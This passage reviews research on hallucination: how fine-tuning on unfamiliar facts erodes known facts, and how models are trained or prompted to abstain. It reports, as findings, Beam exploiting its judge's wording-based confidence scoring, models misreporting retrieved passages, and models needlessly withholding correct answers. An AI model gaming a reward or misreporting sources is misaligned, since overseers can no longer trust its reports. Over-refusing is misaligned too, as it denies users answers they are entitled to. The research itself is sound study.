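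When every training question about an attribute concerned unknown people, the model's accuracy on that attribute for people it did know fell by more than half. Accuracy on the other attributes and on real facts from Wikidata also fell, but by less. Dang and colleagues then varied the share of unknown people. Accuracy declined gradually until unknown people dominated, provided the remaining known people stayed in the training set. When the known people were removed, even a small number of unknown people reduced accuracy severely.

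This suggests that a developer can misjudge the harm by looking only at the total number of new facts. A training set that is 2% new may do more harm than one that is 10% new if the 2% is the only material on a topic, such as a company's product codes. Removing the known people also left the model with fewer examples of that kind of question, so lack of practice may explain some of the difference. But the loss of accuracy on Wikidata facts is harder to explain that way.

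The timing also differs from the 2024 study. Dang and colleagues' main results come from only three passes through the data, and they report that 20 passes are enough to learn most of the new facts. Gekhman and colleagues found little harm before models had memorised the Unknown examples. Even their model trained only on Unknown facts got about 96% of HighlyKnown questions right at its peak. The invented facts may be more fragile, because the model learned them in a short extra round of pretraining rather than from years of text about a real place.

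Learning about unknown people made the model attend less to the person's name when it began its answer and rely more on the rest of the question, which can indicate that the answer should be a degree subject but not which one. Penalising changes in the attention layers reduced the loss of accuracy on the same attribute and on Wikidata facts. On the Wikidata facts, though, accuracy improved while attention to the name fell further, so reduced attention to the name can't fully explain the loss of accuracy.

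The damage spread more to questions with similar wording than to questions with similar meaning. Training a model on one reasoning task about unknown people left its accuracy on that task 25.6% lower than training it on known people did. Accuracy was 16.6% lower on tasks with similar words but a different meaning, and 6.7% lower on tasks with the same meaning in different words.

### Fluent answers about functions the model never learned

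In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model learns the new facts, whereas the studies discussed so far examined what happens to old ones. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,260 questions and answers about Lamini, a software library, updating about 1% of the parameters. On test questions that closely resembled the training questions, about 82% of the model's answers were right, but many contained extra details, and on average the answers were nearly twice as long as the reference answers.

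Porwal and colleagues then tested 39 function and parameter names from the library in stages, and only names that passed one stage went on to the next. The model gave acceptable descriptions of 20 of the 23 names that reveal their purpose, such as "add_data", and 3 of the 16 less obvious names. When asked which function performs a given task, it named nine of the obvious ones and none of the others. When given those nine tasks again with five similar names to choose from, it picked the right one once, which is no better than guessing.

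So the model had learned to write like the documentation without learning much of its content. One of its answers said that Lamini could process audio and video, which the reference answer contradicts. Companies that fine-tune a model on their own documents worry about this kind of failure. But this example is weak evidence that fine-tuning caused it, because the model is old and small, the dataset is tiny, and there was no comparison with the model before fine-tuning. Llama 2 might have been just as likely to invent details about Lamini without the training.

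### Habit or interference

One explanation for these results is that the model learns from examples like *Solo* to answer whether or not it knows the fact. Another is interference, in which storing a new fact disturbs facts that the network stores in a similar way. Kaplan and colleagues compared both with a third possibility, that the model runs out of capacity to store facts.

They taught the small Qwen model which countries thousands of invented places were in. Some places had names that combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both sets used the same wording and the same real countries, and the model learned all the new facts in each. If learning to answer without knowledge creates a general habit of guessing, both sets should do equal damage, since the model knew nothing about either. If the damage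 comes from a shortage of space to store facts, it should depend on how many facts the model learns.

Neither prediction held. With a million new facts, the name-like places cost 39 points of accuracy on real ones, while the identifiers cost at most 4. In a smaller test with 10,000 facts, Kaplan and colleagues made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing parts of the name-like ones with parts of identifiers. They measured similarity to real cities inside the model before any fine-tuning, on a scale where 1 means pointing in the same direction:

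| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Fully name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Their mathematical account treats the model as a memory that links an internal representation of each subject to an answer. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, in proportion to how much the two representations overlap. Over many new facts, the disturbance to an old one grows with S, the sum of the squared overlaps. The chance of forgetting it rises as the following ratio falls:

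m / (η√(S/d)).

Here m is the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer, η is the learning rate and d is the number of dimensions in the representation. A partly known fact should have a small m, so the formula fits the finding that MaybeKnown facts are harmed most.

The formula doesn't fit all the results if we take the published similarities literally. A million identifiers with an overlap of 0.45 give S of about 200,000, while 10,000 name-like places with an overlap of 0.71 give about 5,000. The identifiers should therefore have done far more damage, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10 for the places. A large part of the measured similarity may be common to all text and cause no interference. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative, and its main support is the experiment itself.

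The timing also supports interference. Models pick up the format of answering in the first pass or two, so a habit of answering should appear early. In both Gekhman and colleagues' experiment and the one on Qwen, the loss came later, as the models memorised the new facts. Memorising therefore seems to harm what a model already knows, although Goldberg had thought it was the harmless outcome.

Dang and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. A model that responds to the wording of a question and ignores the name has learned something like a habit of guessing, which would explain why the damage depended on wording. But the identifiers in the Qwen experiment appeared in the same wording as the real places and did little harm. That training set also included known places, which may have kept the model attending to names, just as known people limited the damage when Dang and colleagues kept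 them in the training data.

Interference therefore explains lost facts better than habit does. But it does not obviously affect whether a model will name a gallery for a painting it has never come across, because there is no stored fact to disturb. The experiment with invented places counted only errors about real places the model knew, so it gives no reason to reject the habit explanation for questions the model cannot answer from what it knows. Kang and colleagues' results support a version of that explanation for such questions.

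### What remains unmeasured about confident fabrication

Accuracy on known facts is a poor measure of the behaviour Schulman described. A model could forget a tenth of what it knew and abstain on all of it, which would lower its accuracy without adding fabrications. It could also keep every fact but start answering questions it used to decline, which could add fabrications without lowering its accuracy. In the studies by Gekhman, Kaplan and Dang, each lost fact became a false answer only because the tests used models that answered every question.

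Kang and colleagues directly measured whether a model gave a false answer or said "I don't know", and Gekhman and colleagues did so in a simpler form in their relabelling experiment. Neither study measured the model's confidence in its false answers. Zucchet and colleagues looked at confidence, but during initial training. Huang and colleagues compared confidence before and after supervised fine-tuning, but did not separate the effect of unfamiliar facts from that of the rest of the training data.

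Adding unfamiliar facts therefore plausibly makes a model fabricate more confidently on other questions it can't answer, but this has not been established. A direct test would be to fine-tune two copies of the same model, one with the unfamiliar facts and one without, allow both to abstain, and compare their false answers and confidence on a separate set of questions they can't answer.

### Choosing a remedy

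A developer should decide whether the model needs the new facts. Many fine-tuning projects aim only to teach a format or a tone, and their training data includes unfamiliar facts by accident.

Filtering out unfamiliar examples prevents most of the damage to well-known facts, but someone first has to identify those examples. Gekhman and colleagues did so by sampling 170 answers to each question, and the resulting labels apply only to the model that gave the answers. Filtering too strictly also lowers accuracy on partly known facts, so MaybeKnown examples should stay in the training data.

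**Early stopping** ends training when accuracy on known questions peaks. It takes almost no extra effort and doesn't require sorting the training set, but the model learns few of the new facts. The developer also has to track that accuracy rather than how much judges like the responses. In the Alpaca experiment, judges liked the responses best after four passes, by which time accuracy on known facts had already dropped from 87% to 80%.

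Relabelling, which replaces unfamiliar answers with "I don't know", is the remedy with the most direct evidence on fabrication. R-Tuning, a method for training models to abstain, builds on the same idea. Relabelling requires the same sorting as filtering, discards the new facts and sometimes makes the model abstain needlessly.

For a developer who does want the new facts, Kaplan and colleagues' best method is self-distillation. They train the model for one pass on known facts so that it learns the format, then freeze a copy. As the model goes on to learn new facts, an added penalty discourages its word probabilities from moving away from those of the copy. The table compares this with other options for the small Qwen model:

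| Method | New facts learned | Accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Updating only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Updating only the attention layers protects known facts because the model barely learns the new ones, which makes it a label-free alternative to filtering. Self-distillation avoids most of this trade-off between keeping old facts and learning new ones. It penalizes changes to the model's outputs, and a similar penalty on changes to the parameters was much less effective. Restricting the output penalty to the 76 most likely word-pieces at each position worked as well as using the whole vocabulary, while using 76 random ones did not work at all. This fits the interference account, since the rival answers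 that could displace a stored fact are among the likely ones.

Self-distillation mainly adds the computing needed to run the frozen copy alongside the model. It also worked on Alpaca, where the model finished with 85% accuracy on known facts and judges liked its responses about as much as those from ordinary fine-tuning. Its effect on abstention is unknown, but a penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour will presumably also preserve any existing tendency to guess.

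Dang and colleagues propose a simpler remedy, which is to save some known facts for the end of training. They trained a model only on people it did not know, then finished with known examples that made up 20% of the total. Its accuracy on known people came close to that of a model trained entirely on known facts, and its accuracy on Wikidata facts was slightly higher than that model's. Mixing the same examples in throughout training was less effective. Even when known examples made up only 5% of the total, saving them for the end beat mixing, and it also helped with attributes those examples did not cover. Developers still need some facts they are sure the model knows, but far fewer than if they had to sort the entire training set. They should also check that the model has not forgotten the new facts after this last stage.

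**Retrieval.** The remaining option is to leave the facts out of the parameters and have a search tool supply a passage with each question. This causes no forgetting, and developers can correct a fact by editing a document. But it makes each answer slower, and the search may return the wrong passage or none. Models also misreport what they retrieve, as GPT-5.2 often did with web search in *HalluHard*. The model still has to decide whether to abstain, and it must judge both whether the passage answers the question and whether it remembers the fact.

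## Training a model to abstain on what it only partly knows

Developers can teach a model to abstain by replacing the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", but they must first decide which questions count as unfamiliar. This is easy if the model always gets a question right or always gets it wrong. If it gets the question right half the time, neither the original answer nor "I don't know" is clearly the correct training target. Training methods differ mainly in how they handle such questions.

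### The basic recipe

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, describe a method that much later work builds on. The model answers every training question once. Questions it gets right go into a "certain" set and the rest into an "uncertain" set. In the main version, every question keeps its true answer, followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure". A variant replaces the answers in the uncertain set with phrases such as "It is not known." Later studies often use this variant, and *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) presents it as R-Tuning.

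The variant prevents many errors but also loses many right answers. On questions such as "Which country is Georgi Parvanov a citizen of?", a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with ordinary fine-tuning got about 64 of every 100 right and 36 wrong. The variant got 38 right and 6 wrong, and abstained on 56. If a right answer earns 1 point and an error loses 1, the variant scores only slightly higher than the ordinary model, with 32 points against 27.

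The model may have lost so many right answers because the labels were based on what it could answer before fine-tuning, when it got only 38% of the test questions right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised that to 64%, although the test questions were not in the training set. The model could apparently answer many "uncertain" questions once it had learned the format, or at least guess the answers once it had learned which ones were common.

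A single answer is also a poor basis for a label. Suppose the threshold for answering is 0.75 and the model has a 50% chance of getting a question right. The correct target is "I don't know", but half of such questions will keep an answer as their target because the model happened to get them right. When the chance is 2% or 98%, only one label in 50 is wrong.

This noise does less harm if many training questions look alike to the model, because it then learns the mix of responses attached to them, as in Kang and colleagues' experiments. If its chance of being right on those questions is p, it would learn to abstain with probability 1 − p, which is something close to calibrated confidence. But fine-tuning sets are small, and a model that memorises individual labels learns the noise instead.

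Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that needs no reference answers. They drew ten answers per question and labelled as "unsure" the half of the questions whose answers disagreed most. This version ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the main version did in all six comparisons on factual questions, but in only two of six on multiple-choice exams. But it labels half the questions "unsure" regardless of how many the model knows, and it labels a question "sure" if the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

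### Leaving out the ambiguous questions

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, remove doubtful questions from the training set. Their method, GeoDe, has three steps:

1. The model answers 10,000 questions from TriviaQA. A linear probe learns to predict from its internal state whether each answer is right.
2. For each remaining question, the probe gives a signed distance from its decision boundary, d = (w·x + b)/‖w‖, where x is the internal state and w and b are the probe's learned weights.
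3. The developer keeps the quarter of questions farthest from the boundary. Those on the "known" side keep their answers, those on the other side get "I don't know", and the model trains on the result.

They score the trained model on two things: answering questions the original model got right, and abstaining on those it got wrong. The reliability score combines the two, so a model that does badly on either scores poorly. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, with the probe reading the question before the model answers:

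| Training questions | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Farthest quarter from the boundary | 77.6 | 61.6 |
| Middle quarter | 74.6 | 58.4 |
| Nearest quarter | 73.2 | 58.0 |
| No filter, labels from one answer | 75.0 | 58.7 |
| Only questions with ten right or ten wrong answers out of ten | 76.2 | 60.0 |

Among the tenth of questions nearest the probe's decision boundary, the probe separated known from unknown with an AUROC below 0.6. An and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's beliefs are ambiguous there. But the AUROC is low partly by construction, since the probe gives all these questions nearly the same score. A question can also lie near the boundary because the probe measures the model's knowledge poorly, even if the model always answers it correctly.

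The filter in the last row is simpler than GeoDe and does nearly as well. A question the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly passes the filter only once in 512 times, so nearly all such questions are removed. An and colleagues describe the filter as inferior to GeoDe, but when their probe read the model's state after the answer, GeoDe scored 75.6 and 60.0, no better than the filter. GeoDe's main advantage may be that it takes less computation, because once the probe is trained, it needs one pass over each question instead of ten answers.

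Removing ambiguous questions leaves the model without examples of what to do when it partly knows an answer, so it has to extrapolate from clear cases. The training doesn't specify how bad an error is, so the mix of examples matters instead. In sets of 20,000 examples, a larger share of questions with answers led to more right answers and more false ones.

### How Beam learned to abstain

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes abstention training in a much larger model, with 501 billion parameters. The developers generated short factual questions from documents in Beam's pretraining data, such as which Texas newspaperman is credited with inventing "Two-Alarm Chili". They removed questions that were ambiguous or whose answers change over time.

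Beam rarely abstained at first. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, which can only reinforce responses that the model produces. According to the report, if a share π of responses show a behaviour, training changes the behaviour's log-odds at a rate proportional to π(1 − π). A behaviour found in 1% of responses therefore spreads about 25 times more slowly than one found in half of them.

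The developers therefore began with supervised fine-tuning on a set that was 66% abstentions and 33% correct answers. For each question, they drew 16 responses at each of six levels of reasoning effort from an earlier version of Beam that already had some abstention training. They took abstentions from questions where that model either abstained or was wrong, and correct answers from questions where it either abstained or was right.

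In the reinforcement learning that followed, a correct answer received a reward of 1, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the answer has a more than 50% chance of being correct.

Reflection AI then came close to testing partly known questions directly. It grouped 117 held-out questions by how many of 16 tries the model got right before reinforcement learning, and followed each group through training. Confident errors became less common, while accuracy on the questions classed as known stayed about the same, so training had not simply made the model refuse more of everything. But the groups are small, and with 39 questions in a group, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 8 percentage points.

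Training also made Beam less likely to replace an abstention with a wrong answer when it reasoned more. Before training, Beam gave wrong answers at high reasoning effort to 41% of the test questions it declined at low effort. After training, the share was 12%. The two figures cover different sets of questions because the trained model declines more of them, but this difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

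An earlier version of the reward had five levels, from a confident correct answer down to a confident wrong one, with hedged answers and abstention in between. The developers dropped it because the judge inferred confidence from wording, and the model learned to exploit this. The final judge treats a hedged answer as an abstention, so "possibly Oasis" receives 0.5 whether or not it is right. The reward therefore doesn't encourage Beam to make its hedged guesses accurate, although such guesses could be useful on partly known questions.

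### Why mixed results help one kind of training and hurt another

An and colleagues discarded questions near the boundary, while Beam's developers chose questions with mixed outcomes for reinforcement learning. Their choices differ because the two kinds of training use questions differently.

In reinforcement learning of this kind, the model gives a group of responses to the same question, and training compares each reward with the group's average. The difference is the response's advantage:

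Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r).

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. (Common versions also divide by the spread of the rewards, which changes the size of the advantages but not their signs.)

Suppose Beam gives 3 right answers, 4 abstentions and 9 wrong answers to a question. The average reward is (3 + 2 + 0)/16 = 0.3125. The advantage is +0.69 for each right answer, +0.19 for each abstention and −0.31 for each wrong answer, so training favours abstaining as well as answering correctly. Other mixtures have different effects:

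| Right | Abstained | Wrong | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of an abstention | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 9 | +0.69 | +0.19 | −0.31 |
| 9 | 4 | 3 | +0.31 | −0.19 | −0.69 |
| 4 | 0 | 12 | +0.75 | – | −0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 16 | – | – | 0 |
| 0 | 16 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

With these rewards, the advantage of an abstention is (wrong − right)/32. It is positive exactly when fewer than half of the answers are right, which is the intended threshold. When right and wrong answers are equally common, training neither encourages nor discourages abstention, and neither choice is better.

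The last two rows show why the developers avoided questions with uniform outcomes. Sixteen fabrications all get the same reward, so training does nothing to reduce fabrication. In the third row, there are no abstentions to reinforce. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* explains that penalties have a related limitation, because if every response in a group is an answer, a higher threshold lowers all their scores equally and leaves the advantages unchanged.

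Supervised fine-tuning needs one target per question. If a model answers a question correctly 3 times and incorrectly 9 times, neither "answer" nor "abstain" captures the full result, and a label based on a single attempt would be "answer" a quarter of the time. Beam's developers also avoided this problem, by leaving questions with both right and wrong answers out of their fine-tuning set. The two methods are therefore consistent on fine-tuning, but An and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

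### Training for a particular penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, varied the cost of an error directly. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for an error, and trains a separate model for each λ. The table shows three versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics problems. The scores, per 100 problems, are calculated from the other columns:

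| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at a penalty of 1 | Score at a penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 11% | almost none | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 88% | 6% | 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 63% | 3% | 34% | 60 | 35 |

Training with a penalty of 1 prevented about five errors and lost one right answer. Raising the penalty to 10 prevented only three or four more errors and lost about 25 more right answers. The increase is worthwhile only if an error does at least seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

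High penalties can also make training fail. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a smaller model on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles after 80 training steps, but on only 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on everything.

The threshold rule suggests why. A model trained without a penalty got about 84% of the puzzles right, so at a penalty of 20 it would score −236 per 100 puzzles by answering them all. Until a model can separate the puzzles it can solve from the rest, it scores higher by abstaining on everything. Once it always abstains, the advantages of its responses are all zero, and training does not push it to start answering again.

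These were reasoning problems, but Mohamadi and colleagues found a similar trade-off on medical questions, which depend more on recall. The trade-off also appeared on a second medical test that they had not used in training.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

A single model that adjusted to whatever penalty the user stated would be more convenient than a separate model for each penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one by putting a randomly chosen penalty from 0 to 10 in each prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across that range, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. A model trained on the average penalty did slightly better, which suggests that the single model had largely learned to ignore the changing penalty.

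They also told 11 existing frontier models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 1 to 100 points, on mathematics, medical and science questions. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time while getting over 10% of the questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues later found that four newer models abstained more as the threshold rose, though not enough. The newer models may be better at adjusting to the threshold, or short factual questions may make it easier to detect that an answer is missing.

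Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, used only prompts. They asked the model for a confidence figure, told it the points for each outcome and gave it five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. If the model abstained, they used a second prompt to make it guess, which showed whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one.

If a correct answer earns α, an error loses β and abstaining earns γ, then answering is better only when

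p > (β + γ)/(α + β).

They tested extreme values on GPT-5 mini with PopQA, a set of questions about subjects from famous to obscure. The implied thresholds below follow from the formula:

| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Implied threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.70 | 48% | 90% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.01 | 40% | 94% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 0.99 | 47% | 91% |
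| +1 | −1 | +40 | never answer | 78% | 68% |

Making the penalty for errors a hundred times larger had almost no effect. Raising the reward for abstaining by the same factor had a large effect, but the model still gave 68% of its right answers when abstaining would have earned far more points. The announced points influence how cautious the model is, but they don't set a threshold for when it answers.

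I-CALM may still improve the choice of which questions to answer. Zong and colleagues scored this choice by adding the share of wrong answers withheld to the share of right answers given, then subtracting 1 so that random abstention scores zero. On average over three models, I-CALM scored 28.7% higher than the best alternative that answered the same number of questions. Llama 3 8B accounts for most of that gain, with a score of 0.49 against 0.28. For GPT-5 mini, ranking answers by stated confidence did better than I-CALM (0.48 against 0.44).

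Moon had found that stating a higher threshold barely changed how often models abstained. Moon also trained OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, to answer only when its estimated chance of being right exceeded the threshold in the prompt, using thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 0.5. It answered only 17% at 0.3, although the lower threshold should have led it to answer at least as many.

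The learned abstention was also fragile. At a threshold of 0.75, the model answered 1% of questions, but adding a request to reply in a few words raised that to more than 93%. A version trained at four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should, but the same request undid its abstention too.

Moon's most relevant result for partial knowledge is that a control trained on a different model's labels chose which questions to answer about as well as the model trained on its own labels. OLMo 3 had therefore probably learned which questions are hard in general rather than which ones it could answer itself. In a single run with Qwen2.5-7B, the model's own labels worked slightly better, so this failure may not occur in every model.

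A developer can have the model answer every question and use separate software to withhold answers whose confidence falls below a threshold, so the model doesn't have to interpret the threshold itself. In Moon's tests with a threshold of 0.5, this approach answered 46% of questions with 71% accuracy, whereas models told to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" answered 7%. The approach requires confidence figures that are accurate for the questions users ask.

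### Whether the gains carry over to other questions

That requirement is hard to meet on a new set of questions. Moon adjusted the confidence figures on TriviaQA and then used them on PopQA with a threshold of 0.75. The system answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than it would have by always abstaining. When the figures were adjusted on PopQA and used on TriviaQA, the system was too cautious but did not score worse than always abstaining. A likely reason is that PopQA has many more obscure subjects, so answers given with the same confidence are right less often.

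*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compared two ways of training Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA. One used reinforcement learning to teach the model to answer or abstain. The other left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector, which sees a question with a proposed answer and judges whether it is correct. The selector learned from 8,000 of the model's own answers to 2,000 questions. The table averages results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, on a scale where always abstaining scores zero:

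| Method | TriviaQA: answered | Wrong, out of answers | Score | Natural Questions: answered | Wrong, out of answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in the prompt | 79% | 43% | −0.141 | 57% | 74% | −0.279 |
| Best version with reinforcement learning | 28% | 22% | +0.009 | 10% | 49% | −0.023 |
| Original model's confidence, calibrated | 20% | 23% | +0.024 | 11% | 64% | −0.031 |
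| Trained selector | 31% | 15% | +0.042 | 10% | 43% | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the selector allowed more answers than the calibrated filter and let through a smaller share of errors. Reinforcement learning brought the model from a large loss to about zero, mostly by making it answer far fewer questions. The differences between the four versions of this training were too uncertain to show which was best. In one version, the reward did not depend on the threshold in the prompt, yet the model reduced its answers at the higher threshold about as much as the model whose reward did depend on it.

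On Natural Questions, every method scored worse than abstaining on every question. The selector ranked answers much better than the original confidence figures did, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.65, but its probabilities were too high for the new questions. Grading errors may explain part of the shortfall. A reviewer checked 150 responses from both datasets and found that the automatic grader had marked 40 correct ones as wrong. After those corrections, the selector's score on Natural Questions was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

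GeoDe's advantage over unfiltered training also shrinks outside the dataset it was trained on. With Qwen3-8B, the advantage was 2.6 points on TriviaQA, which An and colleagues used for training, and 0.7 points on SimpleQA.

### Needless abstention

A model can have a low error rate while answering very few questions. When Zong and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, 12% of its answers were wrong, but it answered only 0.2% of the questions. A second prompt, which made it guess, showed that it had withheld more than 99% of its right answers. GPT-5 mini withheld 53% of its right answers when told to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

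Withholding a right answer isn't always a mistake. At a threshold of 0.75, a model with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly should decline them all, but counting every withheld right answer as a mistake would penalize about half of those decisions. Abstention is needless only when the model's chance of being right is above the threshold, and measuring that chance requires making the model answer each question several times.

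Asking again can turn some needless abstentions into right answers. On the logic puzzles, Mohamadi and colleagues took the model trained with a penalty of 1 and repeated each question until it answered, up to 64 times. Abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and wrong ones rose from about 3% to 7%. Roughly 79% of the extra answers were right, so asking again improves the score at a penalty of 1 or 3 points per error but not at 9.
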